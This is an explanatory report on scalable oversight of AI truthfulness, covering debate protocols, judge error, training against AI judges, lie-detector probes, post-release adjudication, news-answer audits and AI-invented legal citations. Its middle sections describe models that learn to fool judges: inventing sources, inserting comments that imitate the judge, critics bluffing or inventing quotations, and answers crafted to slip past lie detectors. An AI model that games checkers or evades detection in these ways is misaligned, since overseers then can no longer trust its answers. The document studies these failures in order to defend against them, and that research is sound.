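In a simplified version of the 100-step example, Bob says that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is flawed, and that each step therefore has a 99% chance of being sound. These estimates are consistent with each other, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then has to pick a step and say whether 99% is too high or too low. If she says it is too low and the step is sound, she gains one point, because Bob was off by one percentage point. If the step is flawed, she loses 99. She doesn't know where the flaw is, so over 100 debates she can expect to gain one point 99 times and lose 99 points once, for a total of zero. Under the ordinary rules, she would have won 99 of those debates.

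Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with computing power comparable to hers who can hold her average reward close to what her correct answers earn. They also proved that an honest Alice is guaranteed a minimum reward against any Bob if she can answer all the smaller claims correctly and her argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small errors in the smaller claims can't easily overturn the conclusion. More exactly, if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then

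probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ (rho) is a number that is low for stable arguments. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. In the 100-step argument, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step is enough to make the conclusion certainly false, as long as exactly one of the errors always occurs.

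The protocol doesn't help an honest prover whose 100 steps are all sound. Bob can dishonestly give the same estimates as before, and Alice gains only one point for showing that he misjudged a step, barely more than the zero she would average with a flawed argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that honest provers will lose when they have only unstable arguments, because this keeps dishonest provers from winning with them. Evaluators who use the protocol therefore lose access to some of the better system's knowledge.

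How much they give up depends on the subject. Conclusions that draw on many uncertain pieces of evidence are often fairly stable, while mathematical proofs usually depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software to verify the mathematical parts and debate for the rest.

The proof has other practical limits. The guarantee for false answers is an average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure a correct verdict on any particular one. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the right answers, so developers would have to find him through training. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so an estimator trained against one chatbot may offer no such protection against another.

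The number of claims per round also has to stay small, because the bound on Bob's computing includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims. For 100 claims, that factor is about 10^90. My simplified example ignores it, but a real debate would have to divide the 100 steps into small groups over several rounds.

An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of its authors found and corrected the mistake. UK AISI had meanwhile used the protocol as the basis for a 2025 outline of how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe.

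### Testing a random piece of evidence

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same kind of stable argument. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in those claims, she loses. Otherwise he picks one at random, and the debate continues with that claim. At the last level, a human judges the final claim.

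Suppose a research agent claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support a certain statistical assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so the agent must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob has no idea which papers are doubtful, he has at least about a 26% chance of finding one of these errors by checking one of the 66 at random.

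If the agent had instead said that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one mistake would eliminate the majority, and a random pick might find that mistake only 2% of the time. Bob can win by objecting that this argument is too sensitive to a single mistake.

For other kinds of argument, Bob calculates how often to pick each claim. Li and colleagues proved that he then catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1 ÷ ρ^d, where d is the number of levels and ρ is the stability measure used earlier. The table compares a stable argument with one in which all 100 steps must hold.

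| Levels | Two-thirds majority (ρ = 4) | 100 necessary steps (ρ = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A single three-level debate would usually miss a false answer, even in the stable case. But if Bob repeats the debate about 190 times, he has a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. If each claim divides into 99 smaller ones, checking everything instead would mean judging about 970,000 claims.

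This guarantee is stronger than that of prover–estimator debate. It applies to each question separately, and each debater does best by being honest and following the rules, whatever the other does. Bob's method doesn't need to be fitted to a particular Alice, which would be useful for a checker dealing with many different systems. An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every claim and find a stable way to divide each one.

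The protocol still excludes the 100-step argument, even when all 100 steps are sound. Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Any method that reliably detects a false answer needs at least roughly ρ^d questions to the human oracle, even if Bob is honest and works with the judge. They call their protocol instance-optimal because it matches this limit on each individual problem. To do better, theorists would have to assume something else about human judgement, such as a structure that the debaters can use.

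The proof assumes everyone agrees in advance how the smaller claims settle the larger one. In the example, they agree to trust a majority of the papers. If the whole field has used the same faulty method, and the judge doesn't recognise the fault, every paper Bob picks will seem to support the agent's claim.

It also assumes that the judge never misjudges the last claim. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of sound claims at random, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 190 debates. Bob could then no longer treat a single loss as proof that she was wrong.

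### Judges who are wrong in predictable ways

A judge can reduce random mistakes by considering a question several times. Systematic mistakes are harder to remove, because the judge makes them every time. Larger juries don't help if the jurors share the same misconception.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes debate rules for a judge who is wrong about at most a small share of questions, ε, when nobody knows which ones. Alice again argues that a statement is true and Bob that it is false. Bob may choose a set of questions, up to that share, and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors.

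Suppose ε is 1% and there are 10,000 equally common questions, so Bob may overrule the judge on 100 of them. If Alice's argument depends on a single answer, Bob can overrule it and win. If she needs a majority of 500 answers and all 500 support her, she still has 400 after Bob overrules 100. As with stability, this rule favours conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

It is unclear which questions should count when measuring how often a judge is right. A judge might be right about 99% of the questions people normally ask, but debaters trained to win could steer their debates towards strange questions, most of which fall in the other 1%. The judge would then be wrong most of the time. Developers can see which questions trained debaters end up asking, but they may not know the ordinary mix of questions well enough to compare the two.

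Bob also can't list in advance every answer he would overrule. Irving suggests asking an earlier copy of Bob, as in cross-examination, whether it would reject each of the judge's answers. The organisers can test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy would have to anticipate much of the debate, which could be very hard.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could decide what ε should be. Many questions people would want a judge to answer have no ground truth to check its answers against, so no experiment can measure how often the judge is wrong. Dai also worried that a small share might be enough to defeat almost any argument. If the question is whether a particular computer program will ever stop, for example, very few possible programs may be relevant to the answer, and Bob could perhaps overrule the judge on all of them without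 exceeding his limit.

Irving replied that ε can sometimes be roughly measured by comparing the judge's answers with the more accurate answers of a team that has more expertise and time. This would at least detect careless mistakes. Huang and colleagues' specialists, for instance, became much more accurate after considering objections to their verdicts. But Huang and colleagues could measure this only on claims whose answers they knew. When nobody knows the answers, the comparison reveals only the mistakes that extra effort corrects, and it will miss any misconception that the judge and the team share.

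Irving's other suggestion was that developers raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". It gives as much protection as is compatible with a useful system, but there is no reason to expect the resulting ε to match the judge's real error rate. A false claim can still win if the judge is wrong more often than ε allows, and sound claims lose needlessly if ε is much too high.

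Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and a manipulator can steer their mistakes in a chosen direction. A rate measured with calm, well-rested judges might therefore be too low for a debate in which one side is trying to exploit the judges.

UK AISI's outline limits the damage by restricting what the system does. It covers an AI system that helps with research inside an AI company, leaves out questions that involve value judgements, and assumes that a few wrong answers can do only a little harm. Even with these restrictions, UK AISI doesn't think anyone can yet use the outline to make a strong case for safety. A 1% error rate might be acceptable for suggestions about which experiment to run next, but it would be too high if one wrong answer could cause a disaster.

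## What happens when systems are trained against the checker

A judge's mistakes matter more when a developer trains a system on the judge's verdicts, because training rewards whatever the judge accepts. Most tests of debate, including those by Elasky and colleagues, don't include such training.

In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process doesn't require the model to intend to deceive anyone.

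Suppose an assistant answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts all 60. Of the 40 wrong answers, half sound hesitant and half cite an impressive source that doesn't exist. The judge accepts 10% of the hesitant answers and 60% of those with a source, for a total of 14 wrong answers. If training leads the assistant to invent a source whenever it is wrong, the judge will accept 24. A developer who doesn't know the correct answers would see the assistant's score rise from 74 to 84, but couldn't tell that it still answers only 60 questions correctly.

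When a judge provides the reward, a system can learn over many rounds to exploit that judge. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### Credible or truthful

In a forum post, a critic of Evans and colleagues' proposal argues that a truthfulness standard in practice enforces credibility. A truthful system makes only true statements, while a credible one rarely makes statements that evaluators would recognise as badly false. Evaluators can penalise only the falsehoods they recognise, so the easiest way for a system to meet the standard is to become credible.

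Ruling out most ways of misleading people may not protect them if the system is still rewarded for misleading them. A strong chess program forbidden to checkmate with its queen would still beat nearly everyone. Similarly, a system that loses reward for blatant falsehoods may use selective truths more often. Users who notice that it no longer states blatant falsehoods may also trust it more.

Penalties that increase with how clearly false a statement is can add to the problem. Hardly anyone would believe that the United States has three billion inhabitants, but many people would believe the false figure of 370 million. The developer would receive a smaller penalty for the second figure, even though it would probably mislead more people.

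Evans and colleagues hope that follow-up questions will expose selective truths. But a system with detailed information about a user may be able to predict when that user won't ask any. A system with little information about the user can't predict this, but it also can't predict what the user is likely to misunderstand.

The critic concludes that such standards would do more harm than good in the near term. Whether that is right depends on how often ordinary training produces statements that seem credible but are false, which researchers can measure.

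### More convincing, but no more accurate

Many developers train chatbots on human ratings. Because rating every answer would be too slow, they train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affects the people who check the answers.

The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the reading questions, they tried two rewards based on human judgments. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed two very simple tests, because people who checked programs in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests themselves. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to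 judge each program. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

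Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it raised the rate at which evaluators approved their answers by 6 to 14 percentage points. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

Before training, the reading model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. The programming model's code became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easier to find.

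When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The imperfect reward, rather than training itself, therefore seems to have made the models misleading.

The models had about seven billion parameters and are now old, and the evaluators worked under time pressure, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. The result still matters because nobody had told the models to mislead people or designed a reward to encourage it. It also casts doubt on detectors tested only on deception that researchers planted. One kind of probe was almost perfect at spotting sabotage by a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on the programs in Wen and colleagues' study.

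### Training with a critic

A critic might stop this drift by pointing out the errors that a system learns to hide. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had already reported that training debaters improved judges' accuracy on questions about hidden passages, but the researchers assigned the debaters their answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether a critic also helps when the system chooses its own answer. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.

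They trained a model of roughly the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using it as both the solver and the critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The judge solved about 67% of the test problems, slightly more than the trained model did at the start, but the trained model soon overtook it.

The judge read each solution and critique and gave eight separate verdicts. If six of the eight accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver and critic could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they wrote for it.

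The researchers compared this with training the solver on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training it on the correct answers. In the first two conditions, they used the correct answers only for measurement. The table shows accuracy on problems kept out of training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held for much longer |
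| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers, which is only two percentage points. The researchers warn that their statistics overstate how certain this difference is, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

After the peak, the judge without a critic accepted more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct. This matters more in practice, because a developer with no correct answers to check against would not know when to stop training. The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. The coefficient declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

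The solver learnt crude tricks, such as inserting comments that imitated the judge or an opponent. 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not develop the same tricks, but it still skipped steps and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

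The researchers also told the solver to give incorrect answers. Training eventually led it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and a critic again made the judge's verdicts more robust. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, because a system that had learnt to deceive might be harder to correct than one that was only told to.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early trials with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic learnt to exploit the judge's tendency to favour longer arguments. It wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in the post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these trials.

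The researchers therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Training worked at all three limits, though with the 150-word limit the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated.

Limiting the length of critiques may protect the judge from long-winded bluffing, but it may also make some real errors harder to expose. A critic can point out in a few words that 7 times 8 is not 54. Showing that a solution has counted some arrangements twice can require working through several cases, which may not fit in a short critique. If the critic can only assert the error, the judge has to find it or trust the critic.

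The researchers also had the correct answers, so they could see that the critic was dominating. On a question such as whether a summary is fair, a developer would find it much harder to tell whether a critic that wins constantly is right or has found a weakness in the judge. A word limit deals with one known weakness, and another judge may have different ones.

Even with the limit, the critic was not honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this, comparing the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer. A critic trained this way may improve the solver, but its objections should not be shown to users as fact-checks.

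In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether by supporting the solution or attacking it. The critic improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded a critic for classifying solutions itself, it learnt to do so reasonably well, so the model could recognise errors. The main difficulty seems to have been convincing the judge, whose verdicts may have been too inconsistent or too hard to change.

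When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations and claim that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no reply. The replies helped even though the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations. In Elasky and colleagues' tests of untrained models, by contrast, rebuttals made no measurable difference.

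### Critics that won with empty objections

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which training made the judge worse. Wells and colleagues trained one model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learnt to harshly condemn every solution, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that the solution looked right, then denounced it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

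Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used problems that their model could already mostly solve. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to wrong ones can win at most 5% of the time, so it has a lot to gain from bluffing. At least a quarter of the solutions in Kenton and colleagues' experiment were wrong, which gave the critic more real errors to find. Problem difficulty probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also exploited the judge until they limited how much it could write.

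The strength of the judge doesn't explain the difference either. Wells and colleagues saw the same behaviour with a small judge and with one as capable as the debaters, although it developed more slowly with the stronger judge. The order of speaking doesn't explain it, since the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment.

The length of the critiques is a more promising explanation. Wells and colleagues' critic could write up to 768 tokens (more than 500 words), several times Kenton and colleagues' limits. But the two teams also used different models, problems and training methods, and Wells and colleagues showed results from only one run of each version. Repeating Wells and colleagues' experiment with a 100-word limit would test this explanation directly.

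Both experiments show that a solver can improve while the critic misbehaves. Suppose a dishonest critic leads the judge to accept only 10% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones. A correct solution still earns ten times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so the solver should learn to be correct. But the same judge would be useless for checking statements, because it would reject nine out of ten sound ones. Better answers after training therefore don't show that the judge's verdicts are reliable.

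It is also unclear whether the critic has to be trained. In an experiment cited by Kenton and colleagues, Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many answers and keeping those that scored best. Adding a critic helped, but improving the critic in the same way added little. In Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary trials, however, critics that stayed fixed did no better than having no critic.

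### Training with a lie detector

A developer could give the judge a lie detector instead of adding an opponent. Training might then teach the system to be honest or to tell lies that the detector misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested which happens.

Researchers built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is that nothing unusual has happened.

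The detector is a probe that reads the model's activations. It sends suspicious answers to a careful reviewer who prefers the truth. A cheaper reviewer, who prefers the lies, handles the rest. The researchers simulated both reviewers by giving a value of 2 to a lie that the detector misses, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie that it catches. If the detector catches a share p of lies, the average value of a lie is

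2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

This is less than 1, the value of the truth, whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. Even a mediocre detector would therefore make honesty the better choice for a system that lied at random. But a system can learn which lies get through, and those are still worth 2.

In one experiment, when a model could try out its own answers during training and the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies, the model ended up deceiving in more than 85% of its answers. With a more sensitive detector, it became mostly honest. Deception also fell when training kept the model close to its original behaviour, and when training used only answers written in advance, which gave the model less opportunity to discover what the detector missed.

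In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (July 2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the original data, the share of a trained model's answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. This is encouraging, because larger models might have become better at evading the detector. However, the trend was reliable only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and the largest model had few runs.

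Even so, about one in seven of the largest model's answers was an undetected lie. The detector's 99% figure was measured on lies somebody had written before training, so it doesn't predict how many lies the detector will catch from a model trained against it.

One answer that went undetected also resembles a selective truth. An activist asks an assistant whether a protest is likely to make an impact. The assistant knows that the target company has obtained the organiser's personal data. The assistant praises the planning and warns about police patrols and counter-protesters, but does not mention the data leak.

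False alarms are another obstacle. When the researchers trained the detector on a different set of questions and set it to catch 90% of lies, it flagged more than 30% of the Qwen models' truthful answers. The detector flagged more than half of truthful answers in some runs where it had learnt from other models' answers but the model trained on its own. Surprisingly, undetected deception stayed at similar levels even when the researchers penalised every flagged answer, truthful or not, without having anyone review it.

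These experiments cover only lies that the conversation contradicts. They don't show what would happen if a developer used this training to make a model honest about a hidden goal. Current detectors are much less reliable at catching lies of that kind.

### When verdicts are few, late and public

Adjudicators of systems in public use would give far fewer verdicts than an AI judge does in training, which should slow the systems in learning to exploit adjudicators' mistakes but may not prevent it. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, they found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many problems, while each problem may need its own mathematics. A fairly small number of verdicts might therefore reveal the errors an adjudicator tends to make, though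 even the smaller training run probably used many more verdicts than people could supply.

Developers can also create more verdicts themselves by training a model to predict an adjudicator's published rulings, then training their product against those predictions. Wen and colleagues' experiment followed the same steps, and what the models learnt from predicted ratings also worked on people who had played no part in the training. Such tricks can carry over between AI judges too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against one judge learnt to write adversarial answers that also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark that relies on an AI judge.

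Evans and colleagues want honest systems to consult a public record of rulings, but that record would also help a developer who only wants to avoid being caught. Keeping the rulings secret would make evasion harder, but honest systems could no longer consult them.

Late verdicts have an advantage because the truth may have come out by then. If an assistant says that a company will publish its accounts on Friday, a persuasive argument can sway a judge who rules on Wednesday, but a judge who rules on Saturday can check whether the accounts were published. Training on late verdicts is therefore closer to training on correct answers, which made models more accurate and less misleading in Wen and colleagues' experiment. This works only for statements that somebody reports and that later events settle. Otherwise, training on reported statements may teach a system to mislead without anyone noticing.

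Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate checker out of training to test whether a system has adapted to the one used in training. Suppose the training checker accepts 95% of a new version's statements, up from 85%, while the separate checker still accepts 80%. The improvement is probably not real. The separate checker should work differently, for example by looking up evidence instead of assessing how convincing an answer sounds, or the same tricks may fool both. It also loses its value if the developer keeps revising the system until it passes, because this favors versions that benefit from the separate checker's mistakes too.

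## Running checks on systems already in use

Once an AI product is public, someone has to run the separate checker and decide which of the product's many statements to check, whose evidence to believe, and what should happen when a statement fails the check.

### From a complaint to a verdict

Suppose a health insurer's AI assistant tells a customer, "Your plan doesn't cover that treatment," when the plan does cover it if a doctor asks for approval first. The customer may then go without the treatment. Evans and colleagues use a similar falsehood to show how a wrong belief can damage someone's health. Under their suggestions for adjudication, an adjudicator would select the statement, interpret it, investigate it, hear the company's reply and give a verdict. The verdict would have consequences and might be appealed.

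Evaluators can find statements to check through complaints or by randomly sampling conversations. Complaints identify suspected falsehoods, while a random sample can also include statements nobody doubted, though most of these will be sound. In both cases, the evaluator needs a record of the whole conversation, because an earlier message may change what a statement means.

The evaluator then has to settle what the assistant claimed. Some listeners would conclude that the insurer never pays for the treatment, and others that it doesn't pay without approval. Evans and colleagues would score each reading for accuracy and weight it by how likely listeners are to adopt it. If 80% would adopt the first reading, which scores 0.05, and 20% the second, which scores 0.95, the statement scores

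0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23

It would fail with a threshold of 0.5. Evans and colleagues see advantages in having someone other than the evaluators do this step, so that all the evaluators judge the same claim.

The investigators can use everything now known, including facts that came out after the statement was made, to decide whether it was false. They judge whether it was negligent only by what the assistant could easily have found out and what its developer or owner should have given it. If the insurer changed its cover last month and never updated the assistant, the insurer is arguably as responsible as if the assistant had had the new information.

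The insurer can reply, for example by showing that the assistant had mentioned approval two messages earlier. Evans and colleagues would also let the AI system present evidence. This is risky because, in tests by Elasky and colleagues, less capable judges often believed a system's defence of a wrong answer. Someone should therefore be able to respond to the system's evidence on the customer's behalf.

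Evans and colleagues want at least some verdicts to come with detailed public reasons. If a statement failed the check, the company could be penalised or its system could lose its certificate. Many verdicts would be provisional, and evaluators would keep reviewing them even if nobody appealed, so that one mistaken verdict doesn't permanently deter AI systems from repeating a true claim. The evaluators could reverse a penalty if the statement later proved true.

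A fine doesn't help other customers who got the same false answer. If the insurer has records of its conversations, it can find those customers and correct the mistake, which probably would help them.

### Cheap checks first, full investigations rarely

Investigating every suspicious statement this thoroughly would be too expensive. Evans and colleagues propose tiers, starting with cheap public software that anyone can run on a mildly suspicious statement and ending with an exhaustive investigation. Each lower tier is meant to predict what the full investigation would conclude. A case moves up if the prediction is very uncertain, or if someone, such as the company that operates the system, pays for the full process. Allowing people to pay favours companies over their customers unless the evaluator also pays for some customers' cases.

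Because full investigations would be rare, each could be expensive. The evaluators could appoint a panel of specialists, or give a jury of ordinary people enough time to learn the subject, and publish a thorough report. If people trust these investigations and can see that the cheaper tiers predict their results well, they have reason to trust the cheaper tiers too. But tiers that predict the results well will also reproduce any mistakes in the full investigations, and if the checking software is public, developers can train their systems against it.

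The example checker that flagged 650 of 10,000 statements, 160 of them correctly, could serve as the first tier. If human review costs £20 per statement, checking the flagged statements would cost £13,000, compared with £200,000 for all 10,000. However, reviewers would not see any of the 40 misleading statements the checker missed unless they also sampled the 9,350 that passed. Only about one in 234 of those is misleading, so a sample of 300 would contain one or two.

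Checks after release can also catch errors that earlier tests could not, because facts change. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the German broadcaster DW, reports that an assistant still named Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's Secretary General after Mark Rutte had taken over. Before the handover, a tester would have marked that answer correct. Companies also connect models to their own documents, as the insurer presumably did, and customers ask questions that testers don't think of. Evans and colleagues point out that conversations with one version of a system can help test the next, since people will probably ask it similar things.

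### How much a clean sample proves

An evaluator may check a random sample and find nothing misleading. If a system misleads at a rate p, the chance that n independent checks all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

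| Random checks, all clean | 95% upper limit on the misleading rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Evans and colleagues suggest searching perhaps the first few hundred conversations after a release. Even if 300 of them were clean, the system could mislead in one conversation in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean checks, and at that rate a product that gives ten million answers a day could still mislead people 10,000 times a day. If one of the 3,000 checks finds a misleading statement, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 0.16%. Getting it back to 0.1% takes about 4,750 checks in total, with no further failures.

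These numbers assume that the checker never misses a misleading statement. If it catches only 80% of them, the evaluator needs about 3,750 clean checks instead of 3,000. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the checker would also flag nearly 190 sound statements among those 3,750, and someone would have to clear each one.

A low average can also hide a serious problem with one subject. Suppose an assistant misleads everyone who asks about a certain medicine, and one conversation in 5,000 is about that medicine. A random sample of 3,000 conversations has a 55% chance of containing none about that medicine. Evaluators can sample more conversations about medicine, but they have to correct for this when they estimate the overall rate.

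### Journalists grade the news

A toolkit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC reports that in June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers by AI assistants to questions about the news. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that the study tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and covered 14 languages. The table combines the main results from the EBU (2025) with a figure for problems of any severity from ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

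| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Serious problem with sources | 31% |
| Major inaccuracy | 20% |
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |

The 45% average doesn't describe any of the assistants well. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, so if each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Its main weakness was sourcing. The full EBU and BBC report found significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the others.

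The study also doesn't measure the share of statements that were misleading. An answer could fail because of a bad citation, and most answers probably contained several claims. If every answer contained ten claims, and one answer in five had a major inaccuracy in a single claim, only 2% of all claims would be wrong. But Evans and colleagues warn that scoring by claims lets a system improve its rate by adding obvious truths, so it is better to report both figures.

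According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the journalists also graded whether answers gave enough context and separated opinion from fact. They could therefore mark down an answer even if every sentence in it was true, which a claim-by-claim checker can't do. But they worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants summarise and compete with. Their grades may still be right, but it would be useful for people with no stake in the result to grade the same answers.

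The study used its own questions rather than a random sample of users' conversations, so its results may not match what people encounter in ordinary use. Such results also go out of date quickly. An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant issues in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news, while the comparable figure in the later study was 37%, according to ASIS International. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that the EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

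The broadcasters could publish their findings but couldn't penalise anyone. The EBU and its members pressed European and national regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism.

### Invented cases in court

Courts can impose penalties, and they have dealt with many AI falsehoods. Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents that cite court cases an AI system made up. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712 decisions worldwide about such material, about 90% of them from that year. By October 2026, one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

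These counts don't show how common the problem is. Damien Charlotin, whose database supplied the 2025 figure, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Fakes that nobody noticed are missing, as are any that a court did not comment on.

The person who files a court document should be the first to check it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that if that person doesn't, the work shifts to judges, law clerks and the opponent's lawyers.

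Lawyers have good reasons to check their opponents' filings for fake citations. Finding one discredits the other side, and the cost of the search can sometimes be recovered. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a case in which the court ordered the plaintiff's lawyers and their firms to cover the defendant's reasonable costs for identifying fabricated citations and seeking sanctions.

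Some lawyers miss false citations in their opponents' briefs. In a California appeal, the court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. WisBlawg's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel's AI Hallucinations?* (2025) reports that the opposing side had missed them and received no fees for its work. In another appeal, judges preparing for a hearing found at least three cases that appeared not to exist and ten that the brief misrepresented. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why he hadn't raised the errors, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

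Judges sometimes miss invented citations too. Charlotin's database includes a murder appeal, *Payne v. The State*, in which Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in May 2026. The entry lists two invented cases and identifies both the prosecutor and the judge as having relied on AI. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it rested on authorities that didn't exist.

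Fake citations are much easier to catch than most misleading statements. A citation normally gives a volume and page number, so a reader with the right database can look it up in minutes. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer. Liu and colleagues planted five kinds of error in excerpts from legal briefs and had AI agents look for them. Nearly all the models found more than 80% of the non-existent cases, but the best, GPT-5, found only 52.8% of the wrong page references.

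GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running Opus 4.8, caught only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the data contained an error. Errors are probably rarer in ordinary filings, so a larger share of the flags there would be false alarms.

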